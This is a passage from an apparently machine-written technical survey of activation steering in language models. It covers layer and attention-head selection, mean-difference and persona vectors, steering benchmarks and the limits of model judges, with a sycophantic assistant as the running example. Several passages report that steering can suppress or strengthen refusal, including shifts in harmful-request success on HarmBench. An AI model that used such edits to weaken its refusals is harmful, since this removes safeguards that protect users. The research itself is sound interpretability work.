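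If the edit covers selected heads, the control should cover the same number of randomly chosen heads. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing heads against random choice, with the same percentage of heads edited each time. The lengths of the mean-difference vectors should also be matched, because randomly chosen heads may have shorter vectors, which would make the control edit weaker.

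Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 10 and shares of heads from 1% to 100%. Success rose with both, leveled off, and then dropped. They tested 16,200 settings on 50 prompts each. The best score among so many settings will be partly due to luck, so a developer should choose the strength and the number of heads on one set of prompts and report results on another. The researchers ran further tests on separate datasets.

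The most demanding baseline for steering is a plain prompt. If a sentence in the system prompt stops the assistant from giving in, steering has to do better than that sentence to be worth using. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on Gemma 2 2B, where the goal was to work a given concept into the model's replies. On scales from 0 to 2, a prompt written by another model raised the expression of the concept by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. The mean-difference vector raised expression by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26.

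When the test was repeated with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, the vector's effect on the concept stayed at 0.31, but the loss of fluency grew to 0.58. Measuring side effects on one kind of prompt can therefore greatly underestimate them on another.

### Limits of model judges

Most of these numbers depend on ratings from a language model judge. Izawa and colleagues checked their judge against three people, who agreed with it on 92.8% of pairs of replies for traits and 91.7% for coherence. But in every pair, the judge had scored one reply above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The agreement therefore shows that the judge can tell good text from bad, but it is little evidence that the judge can tell a coherence of 84 from 88, which the trade-off score relies on.

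The judge may also mistake style for damage. Replies with low coherence scores often had words in all capitals and few line breaks, especially when the target was a passionate, humorous or sycophantic persona. In the recycling example, coherence was 78 before any steering, below the floor of 80, perhaps because the judge marked the jokes down.

Yang and colleagues took their judge from *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025). In a small test with five people, the judge's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.58, and the people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.57. The judge's ratings therefore matched people's ratings about as closely as those matched each other, but the agreement was only moderate in both cases.

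A second model judge can't replace human raters. Ong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between two judges from different model families, yet blind human ratings reproduced the main judge's ordering on only 4 of 15 headline behaviors. When a behavior can be checked against a known answer, it's better not to use a judge. For example, a developer can count how often the assistant abandons a correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

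### What the steering benchmarks measure

AxBench asks a model to respond to ordinary instructions while a steering method pushes it toward one of 500 concepts. The judge gives separate scores from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$O=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 combine to 1.5, while a zero on any of the three makes the combined score zero. This penalizes a method that gets the concept into the reply by ignoring the question. However, the relevance score measures only whether the reply is on topic, so a reply that discusses the subject without doing what the user asked can still get full marks.

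Wu and colleagues chose the strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. Prompting performed best, followed by fine-tuning, and nearly all the steering methods did much worse. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a large set of candidate features, did especially badly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underestimated sparse autoencoders. They picked features with labeled data and chose a separate strength for each feature, which they say AxBench had not done. The features then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, but still did worse than prompting. Because they changed both the features and the rule for choosing strength, it's unclear how much each change contributed.

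SteerScope, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures far more side effects. It adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) and refusal of harmless requests. Across 23 methods and two sizes of Gemma 2, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage on average. This held under nearly all of a million random weightings of the eleven side-effect measures, but when the weights fell mostly on a few measures, it failed in about a tenth of cases.

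The average can hide a serious problem, because losing one skill completely adds only 0.09 to it, the same as losing nine percentage points on every skill. The measures also ranked the methods differently, and refusal of harmless requests was weakly or negatively correlated with most other measures. A developer who cares about refusal should look at that result separately.

According to Yang and colleagues' survey, other benchmarks are narrower. SteeringSafety covers nine aspects of safety, and CLaS-Bench covers control of the output language across 32 languages. FaithSteer-BENCH tests reliability under changing conditions, but it tests each method at only one strength.

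AxBench and SteerScope provide little evidence about where to steer. AxBench used the residual stream at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B model. SteerScope applied every single-site method to the residual stream at layer 20 of both models, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% through the larger. Fixing the site makes the comparison of methods fairer, but a vector that does badly at layer 20 might do much better at another layer or in a few attention heads.

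## Steering the residual stream

Researchers steer the residual stream more often than any other site. The method needs only one vector and one layer, and the developer doesn't have to know which components produce the behavior. For the assistant that gives in to objections, the procedure is:

1. Collect conversations in which the model gave in and conversations in which it kept its answer. Set some aside for validation and testing.
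2. Run the model on both groups and compute the mean difference at every layer. One pass per conversation covers all the layers.
3. Steer at each layer in turn on the validation conversations, over a range of strengths, and keep the layer with the best trade-off between behavior and coherence.
4. Decide which tokens get the vector: the prompt, the reply or both.
5. Sweep the strength in smaller steps at that layer, then test the chosen setting on new conversations.

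Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, followed much the same steps to get a vector for solving math problems. They sampled four attempts at each of 512 problems and contrasted the attempts that reached a verified answer within a token budget with all the others. They scaled every activation to length 1 before averaging, scaled the difference to length 1 as well, and called the result $d$. The edit was

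$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \alpha\,\lVert x_t\rVert\, d$$

at the last prompt token and throughout the reply. The factor $\lVert x_t\rVert$ keeps the edit in proportion as activations get longer through the layers. If $d$ is perpendicular to the activation, a strength of 0.5 turns it by about 27 degrees in any layer.

To choose the layer and strength, Lu and colleagues had the model finish the openings of attempts from the second group, on problems they had not used for the vector. In an 8B reasoning model from DeepSeek, the chosen setting raised the share of correct answers from 26.6% to 66.0%. They chose and scored the setting on the same problems, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

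### How one edit spreads

Suppose the developer adds $c = \alpha v$ to the stream entering a Llama layer. Write $r_t$ and $r'_t$ for the stream's root mean square before and after the edit, and $G$ for a diagonal matrix of the normalization's learned factors. A head's query becomes

$$q'_t = \frac{r_t}{r'_t}\,q_t + \frac{1}{r'_t}\,W_Q G c$$

The old query is rescaled and shifted, and the same happens to the key, the value and (after attention) the input of the MLP. To see what this does to attention, ignore the rescaling and the rotation for word order, and write $\delta_q$ and $\delta_k$ for the shifts. The score between tokens $t$ and $s$ is then proportional to

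$$(q_t+\delta_q)\cdot(k_s+\delta_k) = q_t\cdot k_s + \delta_q\cdot k_s + q_t\cdot\delta_k + \delta_q\cdot\delta_k$$

If the developer steers every token, the last two terms are the same for every $s$, so they cancel in the softmax and attention changes only through the query. In a real model, the terms cancel only approximately. If the developer steers only the reply, the two terms apply to the reply's tokens but not to the prompt's, so attention also shifts between the prompt and the reply.

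The layer adds its changed outputs to the stream, and the next layer receives those changes along with $c$ itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector added to the stream entering layer 16 (of layers 1 to 32) reaches 544 attention heads and 17 MLPs. Any component that uses the vector's direction can respond, which makes the site powerful but also causes side effects when components use that direction for another purpose.

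Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens at the extremes. They write the steered stream at the end of the model as

$$x + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $x$ is the unsteered stream and $R(\alpha)$ collects the responses of all the later components. Because each component receives a normalized input, $R(\alpha)$ stays bounded however large $\alpha$ gets. With enough strength at every token, $\alpha v$ therefore swamps everything else, and the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt. At a strength of 200, the most likely tokens under a sycophancy vector included "brilliant", "admiring" and "impeccable".

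They analyzed weak steering in a much simpler model that has no attention and has learned its training data perfectly. Its prediction loss rises with the square of the steering strength, while the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve. Doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the added loss, but that loss is very small at first. Tests on eleven language models mostly showed the same shapes. Real models haven't learned their data perfectly, though, so steering can also improve their performance, as it did on Lu and colleagues' math problems.

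### What the mean difference minimizes

Im and Li give the usual mathematical argument for the mean difference. Take pairs of activations from the same question, $h_+$ with the behavior and $h_-$ without it, and look for the one vector that best moves each $h_-$ onto its partner:

$$L(v)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v\rVert^2$$

Their theorem is that $v = \mathbb{E}(h_+ - h_-)$ minimizes this error. They prove it by setting the gradient to zero. It also follows from writing $\delta = h_+ - h_-$ and $\bar\delta$ for its mean, which gives

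$$L(v) = \lVert v-\bar\delta\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta-\bar\delta\rVert^2$$

The first term is zero only when $v=\bar\delta$. The second measures how much the differences vary across pairs, and no fixed vector can reduce it. For example, if half the pairs differ by $(4,3)$ and half by $(4,-3)$, the best vector is $(4,0)$, which misses every target by 3. *Kernelized Activation Steering* describes this case, in which the mean difference sends activations into the gap between two clusters. It also points out that two groups with the same mean give no steering vector, even if they differ in other ways.

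The theorem holds at any site and in any layer, so it gives no reason to prefer the residual stream. It is about distances between activations, and the closest activation may not produce the best text. The error is smallest at a steering strength of $\alpha = 1$, but Im and Li, like most researchers, tune the strength on validation data.

### Im and Li's comparison of extraction points

Experimental evidence supports steering the stream. Im and Li took mean-difference vectors from four points in each layer of a 7B Llama chat model from 2023: the attention output, the stream between attention and the MLP, the MLP output, and the stream leaving the layer. They measured the average probability of the answer letter that matched the target behavior. This probability rose toward the middle of the model, peaked around layer 13 of 32, and then declined. Vectors from the stream leaving the layer tended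 to do best.

In Llama, adding a fixed vector to the MLP output has the same effect as adding it to the residual stream leaving the layer, so any difference in results between those two points must come from the vectors themselves. Their lengths may explain part of the difference. If the MLP output's vector were a fifth as long as the stream's, then multiplying it by 3, the largest multiplier in Im and Li's comparison of methods, would make it only 0.6 times as long as the unscaled stream vector.

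They also chose the layer and site using the mean difference, then compared all the steering methods there, which may have favored the mean difference. All the accuracies are even-numbered percentages, which suggests about 50 test questions per behavior, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

The scores also depend heavily on the multiple-choice format. The average probability of the refusing answer was 88% with the refusal vector added and 23% with it subtracted. When the model wrote its own replies, GPT-4 rated them 10 out of 10 for refusal with the vector added and 9.6 with it subtracted. Part of the gap may come from steering strength, since the written test used multipliers of 1 and −1. Still, on written replies, the classifier's vector had a larger effect than the mean difference for three of the seven behaviors, including corrigibility (willingness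 to accept correction). The location study therefore supports starting with the stream near layer 13 in this model, but doesn't show that it's the best site for controlling what a model writes.

### Harm to answers that were already right

Im and Li also looked separately at questions on which the unsteered model already preferred the target answer. On these questions, adding the mean difference lowered the average probability of that answer for all seven behaviors, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The classifier's vector raised it for all seven, by 1 to 12 points. Their explanation is that the theorem's objective moves negative examples onto positive ones and does not account for what happens to examples that are already positive. Vector length probably matters too, because the classifier's vector was much shorter and less likely to overshoot.

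The size of the harm is uncertain because it is hard to reconcile with the main results. For corrigibility, steering gave an average probability of 86% over all questions. A fall of 44 points on the questions the model already got right leaves at most 56% there, so those questions could make up at most about a third of the test. But adding and subtracting a principal-component vector both gave an accuracy of 62%, which suggests that the unsteered model was right on about 62% of the questions. The 44-point fall and the 86% average probably come from different steering strengths.

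*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) cites an earlier study in which steering a layer moved between 3% and 50% of examples the wrong way, depending on the model, dataset and layer. An average gain can hide harm to many examples, so a developer should report separately how steering affects conversations in which the assistant would have kept a correct answer without it.

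### Why middle layers tend to work best

In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a newer 8B Llama model. Steering toward conscientiousness did almost nothing in early layers and worked at layer 15, but at some other layers it was worse than no steering.

A likely explanation is that early layers still mostly represent individual words, so the mean difference there captures wording more than behavior, while a change near the end leaves the model few layers to act on it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' results support the explanation for early layers, because at very high strength, vectors in middle and late layers promoted words more closely related to the concept than vectors in early layers did. The explanation for late layers is less certain. Sinii and colleagues' trained vectors greatly improved math at the second-to-last layer, so late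 layers can respond to the right vector.

Several neighboring layers may work about equally well. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, steered two 8B models and found that the effective layers formed a middle band with similar vectors. The average cosine similarity was 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere. Steering several of these layers at once therefore multiplies the dose. Three vectors of length 1 with pairwise cosines of 0.65 add up to a vector of length

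$$\sqrt{3+6\times 0.65}\approx 2.6$$

This may explain one of their results on Llama. On questions about wanting to create allies, the unsteered model gave the trait-consistent answer an average probability of 81%. Steering the single best layer raised this to 90%, but steering the three layers that worked best individually, at full strength, left it at 81%.

A full layer sweep takes many runs, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Picking the layer where a linear measure best separates the two groups of activations can work worse than picking a layer at random. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on a 3B Qwen model, the score was 64.3% without steering, 63.9% when steering at a random layer, and 61.1% when steering at the most separable layer.

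TopoSteer instead scores each layer by how widely the differences between paired examples are spread. It treats each difference as a point, connects the points with the shortest possible network of lines, and prefers the layer with the longest network. On the same model, a version that uses only the directions of the differences picked layers that gave 71.8%. It's odd that preferring a wide spread works, because disagreement between pairs is the error that Im and Li's best vector can't remove. A layer where the mean difference fits the examples well isn't necessarily a good layer to steer.

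The direction-only version beat LayerNavigator, an earlier selection method that combines separability with consistency of direction, in 10 of 15 comparisons. The main version, which also uses the lengths of the differences, won 7 and lost 7. Both steered every layer at a multiplier of 1, so layers with longer vectors got larger edits. On a 7B Qwen model, every method of choosing a single layer scored between 85.6% and 85.9%, so the choice of method hardly mattered. A validation sweep is still the safest method when the developer has the resources to run one.

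### Choosing a layer for each input

The layer that works best on average may be a poor choice for a particular input. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, measured how strongly each example responded to steering at each layer, using the slope of the model's answer preference across seven steering strengths. Across 13 behaviors, the best layer for an example averaged 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in a 32-layer Llama model, and 6.5 layers away in a 40-layer Qwen model. Choosing the best layer for each example in hindsight improved the average slope by 55% in the Llama model and 86% in the Qwen model.

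A deployed system has to predict which layer to steer. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the layer from an embedding of the prompt, and it achieved part of the possible gain. In Llama, the average slope rose from 1.26 to 1.50, and the share of examples that moved in the intended direction rose from 75% to 85%. In Qwen, the slope rose from 1.49 to 1.68 and the share from 83% to 85%.

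Nelwan and Wicaksono's experiments cast doubt on how much of such a gain comes from finding the right layers. They predicted three layers per input for yes/no questions about personality traits. On inputs where the unsteered model wasn't already at least 99% sure of the trait-consistent answer, the predicted layers achieved 93% of the best possible improvement in Llama and 66% in Aya. But they also tried a simpler system, which used a classifier to choose between two fixed sets of layers, one for questions where "yes" matches the trait and one for questions where "no" does. The full predictor beat the simpler system in only 4 of 12 tests on Llama and none of 12 on Aya.

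Much of the benefit therefore came from predicting the answer. This could also explain part of Gadgil and colleagues' multiple-choice results, though it fits less well with the gains they found on longer answers. The best layers do still vary somewhat between inputs. When Nelwan and Wicaksono swapped them between inputs that had the same correct answer, performance fell in all twelve tests.

When the evaluation included inputs on which the model was already nearly certain, much of the advantage over fixed layers came from avoiding damage to those inputs. For the assistant, detecting when steering is needed may therefore matter more than finding the perfect layer.

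### Token positions

Some researchers steer every token, some steer only the reply, and some describe adding the vector to the last token at each generation step. The effect of this last method can depend on whether the implementation uses a key-value cache. With a cache, it steers the final prompt token and then each token of the reply, because the cache preserves the effects of earlier edits. Without a cache, the model recomputes all earlier tokens at every step, and code that edits only the last position leaves them unsteered.

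In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared steering the question and reply with steering the reply alone, and found no substantial difference for personality traits. How the steering strength varies between tokens mattered much more. They measured how prompting for sycophancy changes the residual stream in Llama 3.2 3B, and found large changes at some tokens and almost none at others. A fixed vector changes every token equally, including those the prompt would barely change.

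They therefore trained a vector $v$ together with a rule that sets its strength from the activation itself:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot x_t + b)\,v$$

Training aimed to reproduce the activations that a successful prompt produces. The methods were compared at a coherence of 80 out of 100, with one layer steered and trait scores averaged across evil, sycophancy and hallucination. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean difference scored 50, a trained vector with constant strength 89, and one with variable strength 99. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same three methods scored 75, 72 and 83.

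At the coherence level of prompted replies, the same three methods scored only 30, 50 and 75 in Llama, while prompting and variable-strength steering in every layer both scored 96. The steering methods all edit the residual stream, so a weak result from a mean-difference vector in one layer is little evidence of how well steering the residual stream can work.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, along with a pipeline that automates the collection of examples for traits such as sycophancy. As Heyman and Vandeputte describe it, the pipeline starts with five instructions that encourage the trait, five that discourage it, and 20 questions. Sampling ten replies for each pairing of instruction and question gives 1,000 replies for each type of instruction. A language model judge removes replies that are incoherent or don't follow the instruction. The persona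 vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two remaining groups, usually averaged over each reply's tokens, and the developer adds it to the residual stream.

The best layer depends on both the trait and the model. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) took its layers for Qwen2.5-7B from earlier work, using layer 20 of 28 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination. For Llama 3.1 8B, it used layer 16 of 32 for both traits. Subtracting the trait's vector during generation brought the trait below 6% in every model, from starting levels of 4–34%. Coherence stayed above 89%, except that suppressing hallucination in Llama lowered it to 40% at the highest strength.

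A steering vector may be less specific than its name suggests. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), opposing persona vectors either moved the scores for both ethical frameworks in the same direction or left them unchanged in OLMo and Qwen models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, can reduce sycophancy without any examples of sycophancy. The best ones were 68% as effective as a mean-difference vector made specifically for sycophancy in a Gemma model and 98% as effective in a Qwen model, despite low cosine similarity to it. A skeptic vector might suit the assistant, but the developer would have to check that the assistant still accepts valid corrections.

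Tang and colleagues also tested preventative steering, which adds the persona vector while fine-tuning on data that would teach the trait. Fine-tuning then shifts the weights less toward the trait, and the developer removes the vector afterward. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of harmful HarmBench requests fell from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B, although hallucination itself remained above 70%. The fine-tuning data had probably weakened refusal, and the vector may have counteracted this. With the sycophancy vector in Llama, HarmBench success rose from 8% to 12%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark, XSTest, fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. MMLU and coherence scores did not reveal these changes in refusal. Tang and colleagues did not run the safety tests on models steered during generation.

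## Finding the attention heads to steer

A developer can try the residual stream at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but there are about 178 million ways to choose just three of its 1,024 attention heads. Researchers therefore score each head separately, edit the ones with the highest scores, and tune the number of heads along with the steering strength. Most scores measure either how clearly a head's output shows the behavior or how much the behavior changes when the output does. (Izawa and colleagues chose their persona heads with a contribution score.)

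### Reading the behavior from a head's output

Inference-time intervention ranks heads with linear probes. For the assistant that gives in to objections, the procedure would be:

1. Run the model on conversations in which it gave in and conversations in which it kept its answer, and record every head's output at the last token of the reply.
2. For each head, train a linear probe on most of the conversations to tell the two groups apart.
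3. Rank the heads by the accuracy of their probes on the remaining conversations, and keep the top few dozen.
4. During generation, add a scaled mean-difference vector to the output of each chosen head.

The probes only determine which heads to edit. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) repeats this procedure and includes a control that edits the same heads at the same strength but reverses every vector. If the reversed edit has the same effect as the original, the effect doesn't depend on the vectors' direction.

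A linear probe works only if a flat boundary separates the two groups. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, use a nonlinear readout instead. For each head, they train a small network that compresses the output at the last token, cuts the result into eight pieces, and replaces each piece with the nearest of 32 learned vectors. This turns the output into a sequence of eight code numbers, $\kappa$. Training rewards codes from which the network can reconstruct the original output, and pulls examples of the same behavior together. Two more networks then learn how probable each sequence is with the behavior ($p_+$) and without it ($p_-$), which gives every example $x$ a score:

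$$r(x) = \log p_+(\kappa) - \log p_-(\kappa)$$

The head's own score is the probability that a random example with the behavior gets a higher $r$ than a random example without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Training takes about 50 seconds per head, so 1,024 heads take about 14 hours one at a time, or less if trained in parallel.

Zhan and colleagues then add mean-difference vectors to the 48 best heads, making larger edits to heads with higher scores. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions, this raised the accuracy of the 7B Llama 2 chat model from 28.5% to 37.0%, compared with 32.8% for inference-time intervention. Using the same strength for every head gave 36.9%, so the gain came mainly from the choice of heads.

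REAL's largest gain over inference-time intervention, a relative improvement of 81.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is that large mainly because the older method lowered accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%. REAL raised it to 44.4%, about four points better than no steering. Zhan and colleagues suspect that grouped-query attention caused the older method's failure, but it isn't clear why it would, since head outputs stay separate.

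### Why a readable signal may not be a causal one

A probe can detect a behavior in a head that doesn't help produce it. By the last token of a sycophantic reply, the assistant has already apologized and switched answers, so a probe on any head that attends to the apology can perfectly separate sycophantic replies from the others. Editing that head may do nothing to prevent the next apology. It may be better to record activations before the reply starts, especially since Genadi and colleagues found that the heads that influence sycophancy attend disproportionately to the user's expressions of doubt.

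A signal that is present before the reply may still have no effect, because later components may not use it. Suppose one entry of head A's output is 2 whenever the model is about to give in and 0 otherwise, but nothing later in the model uses it. The matching entry of head B averages 1 when the model is about to give in and 0 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case, and each unit adds 0.8 to the log-odds of giving in. A probe on head A is always right and a probe on head B is right about 69% of the time, so ranking the heads by probe accuracy puts A first. But if we subtract each head's mean difference from its output, only the change to B has an effect. It lowers the log-odds by 0.8, which would take a 50% chance of giving in down to 31%.

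Probe accuracy also doesn't depend on the size of a signal. If one head's mean-difference vector is a hundred times as long as another's, and its noise is a hundred times as large too, both heads get the same accuracy.

### Changing a head and measuring the effect

The simplest causal test is to set a head's output to zero, called a knockout. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports that zeroing three heads in Gemma 4 26B, a multimodal model, reduced the accuracy of its direct answers on a relational matching task to chance. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the same knockout left its accuracy at 100%. Heads that control a short answer may therefore have little influence on a long one, so developers should score heads on the kind of reply the assistant will give.

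A knockout removes everything the head writes, including whatever is the same with and without the behavior. If a head's output is $(10, 1)$ with the behavior and $(10, -1)$ without it, zeroing the output mostly tests the effect of losing the 10. Activation patching instead replaces the output with its value from a contrasting run, which here would change only the second entry. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

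Knockouts and patching can give different results. If two heads carry the same signal, zeroing one may change nothing because the other still supplies it, but patching in a contrary signal can still change the answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes this point and also warns that a successful patch doesn't prove the chosen heads are sufficient by themselves, since the rest of the model is still running.

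Patching every head separately is expensive. With 1,024 heads and 50 pairs of prompts, it takes at least 51,200 patched runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a gradient instead. If $M$ is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of one reply minus that of another, then the estimated effect of patching head $h$ is

$$\nabla_{o^h} M \cdot \left(o^h_{\text{contrast}} - o^h_{\text{orig}}\right)$$

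where the two outputs come from the contrasting and original prompts. Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair cover every head. The estimate assumes that $M$ changes in a straight line as the head's output moves from one value to the other, so it can miss a head whose effect starts slowly and then rises sharply. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that it usually correlates strongly with the true effect, except in the first and last layers.

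All these methods score heads one at a time, so they can miss heads that matter only in combination. A greedy search adds heads one by one, measuring each candidate together with the heads already chosen. The forum post *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* used this search to choose 17 of 1,008 heads, patching between a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and the original model. The medical tests used only 30 to 36 questions, so the results are preliminary.

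### Learning a scale for each head

Training can also find the heads. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, freeze the model's weights and give every head a vector $a^h$ that rescales each entry of its output:

$$o_t^h \leftarrow (1 + a^h)\odot o_t^h$$

They train these vectors on a few hundred examples of the task, with a penalty that pushes them toward zero, and select the heads whose $a^h$ is longest after training. They then discard the scaling vectors and train a new vector to add to the output of each selected head. Ranking heads by trained additive vectors worked less well, perhaps because rescaling can only strengthen or weaken a head's existing output, which limits overfitting.

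The experiments tested the choice of heads separately from the choice of vectors. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B answered 28.4% of questions correctly without steering and 33.4% with inference-time intervention. Training new vectors for heads chosen by inference-time intervention's probe method raised accuracy to 57.1%. Training them for the heads LoFiT selects gave 58.1%, and for random heads 46.6%, with 32 heads edited each time. Most of the improvement over inference-time intervention therefore came from training the vectors, although accuracy was more than ten points higher with selected heads than with random ones.

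Across three models and three tasks, the gaps were smaller, with 73.4% for LoFiT's heads, 71.9% for the probes' and 69.4% for random heads. In a test of reasoning about family relationships, random heads did about as well as selected ones, and slightly better in the 13B model. Using heads selected for a different task lowered TruthfulQA scores by up to ten points, and was sometimes worse than using random heads. Once the vectors were trained, REAL's heads improved on LoFiT's by only 1.3 to 1.5 points on TruthfulQA.

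### Generative Causal Mediation

Patching studies usually measure the effect on a single token, such as "Paris". But no single token shows whether a reply is in verse or whether a critique is too kind. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues therefore measure the effect on whole replies, a method they call Generative Causal Mediation. They start with pairs of nearly identical prompts that lead to different behavior:

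- **Refusal:** instructions for planting a flower or planting a bomb.
- **Sycophancy:** a request to critique a haiku that the user says they love or hate.
- **Verse:** a question with an instruction to respond in prose or in verse.

Each task has 50 pairs. The model answers both prompts, giving an original reply $r_o$ and a contrasting reply $r_c$. The researchers then run the original prompt $p_o$ with one head's output patched from the contrasting prompt, and compare the log-probabilities of the two replies:

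$$\mathrm{IE}(h) = \log P(r_c \mid p_o, \text{patched } h) - \log P(r_o \mid p_o, \text{patched } h)$$

Suppose that without any patch, a prose prompt gives the verse reply a log-probability of −300 and the prose reply −100, a difference of −200. If patching one head changes these to −290 and −104, the difference becomes −186, so the patch has moved the model 14 units toward verse. The formula leaves out the unpatched difference, but that difference is the same for every head, so the ranking doesn't change.

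The team tested head rankings from activation patching, attribution patching, knockouts and probes, as well as random selection, on Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo 2 13B and SOLAR 10.7B. They combined each ranking with three kinds of edit: adding the mean difference, overwriting the head's output with its scaled average on contrasting prompts, and ReFT, which trains a small edit to produce the contrasting reply. For every combination of model, task and edit, they averaged success over 120 settings (ten strengths for each of twelve shares of heads). A reply counted as a success only if the judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave it full marks for the behavior, relevance and fluency.

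The overall averages hide large differences between the edits, which appear when the published results are averaged separately for each one:

| How the heads were chosen | Mean difference added | Output overwritten | Trained edit | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
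| Random heads | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Knockouts | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

With mean-difference vectors, patching did clearly better than the other methods, and even knockouts beat probes. When the edit overwrote the head's output, probes nearly matched patching and in some cases did much better. For verse on Qwen, for example, probes averaged 0.45, compared with 0.20 for activation patching. The gradient estimate takes less compute than full patching and did as well throughout.

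These averages measure how well a ranking works across a wide range of settings, including many that no developer would use. They also understate the differences between rankings for small sets of heads, because ten of the 120 settings edit every head and are identical for all five methods. The reported p-values, some as small as $10^{-43}$, exaggerate the certainty because the calculation counts thousands of settings on the same 50 prompts per task as separate evidence.

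The success rate is much higher with tuning. For every model and task except refusal on SOLAR, the team found a setting that succeeded at least 80% of the time and edited at most 5% of the heads.

### How much the choice of heads matters

Some of the same experiments suggest that choosing heads may be unnecessary. On some models and tasks, adding the mean difference to all heads at a strength of 1 worked about as well on the original prompts as stronger edits to selected heads. When the mean difference was added only to selected heads, the best setting for refusal on Qwen used 9% of the heads at a strength of 7 and succeeded in 94% of cases. Editing every head amounts to steering the attention output in every layer, so the heads don't need to be ranked.

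Editing all heads also did little damage to MMLU scores, though it sometimes made replies less fluent or less relevant. The rankings that found the smallest effective sets of heads tended to lower MMLU scores the most, probably because a few heads need much stronger edits to produce the same behavior. Editing fewer heads therefore doesn't guarantee fewer side effects.

Zhan and colleagues found that editing all 1,024 heads of the Llama 2 chat model lowered TruthfulQA accuracy to 17.8%, from 28.5% without steering. Editing 30 heads at the same strength per head raised it to 39.8%. Because the strength per head was fixed, the total edit grew with the number of heads, so the drop may be due to the larger total edit rather than to the number of heads itself.

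For sycophancy, editing a random 3% of heads could succeed 100% of the time. The test may have been easy. The judge had to decide whether the steered critique pointed out more flaws than the original, so a model that found fault with every haiku would pass. Success is therefore weak evidence that editing the same heads would stop an assistant from abandoning a correct answer while still letting it accept a valid correction.

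Training the edit also reduces the benefit of choosing heads well, because a trained edit can adapt to whichever heads it is applied to, while a mean difference is only as useful as the signal already in the head. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made 18 comparisons for each kind of edit, across three models, three tasks and two baselines (probes and random heads). At least one of their three causal rankings was significantly better than the baseline in 94% of comparisons when they added the mean difference, 78% when they overwrote the output, and 44% when they trained the edit. These figures favor the causal rankings, since only one of the three had to beat the baseline in each comparison.

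In *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, Doan, Le and colleagues (2026) learned which individual dimensions of an activation to edit. On four behaviors, editing 10–30% of the dimensions kept 97–100% of the effect of editing all of them.

Settings that worked on the original prompts didn't reliably work on new ones. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested their best settings on other datasets, with 300 samples per task. The success rate was 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse, depending on the model. The original scores were probably too high, because they used the same 50 prompts to rank the heads, compute the vectors and test them. They also computed a separate vector for each token position in the prompt. That suits haiku requests that differ by one word, but the new sycophancy prompts, in which experts share their opinions, were laid out differently.

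### Localization and the editing of facts

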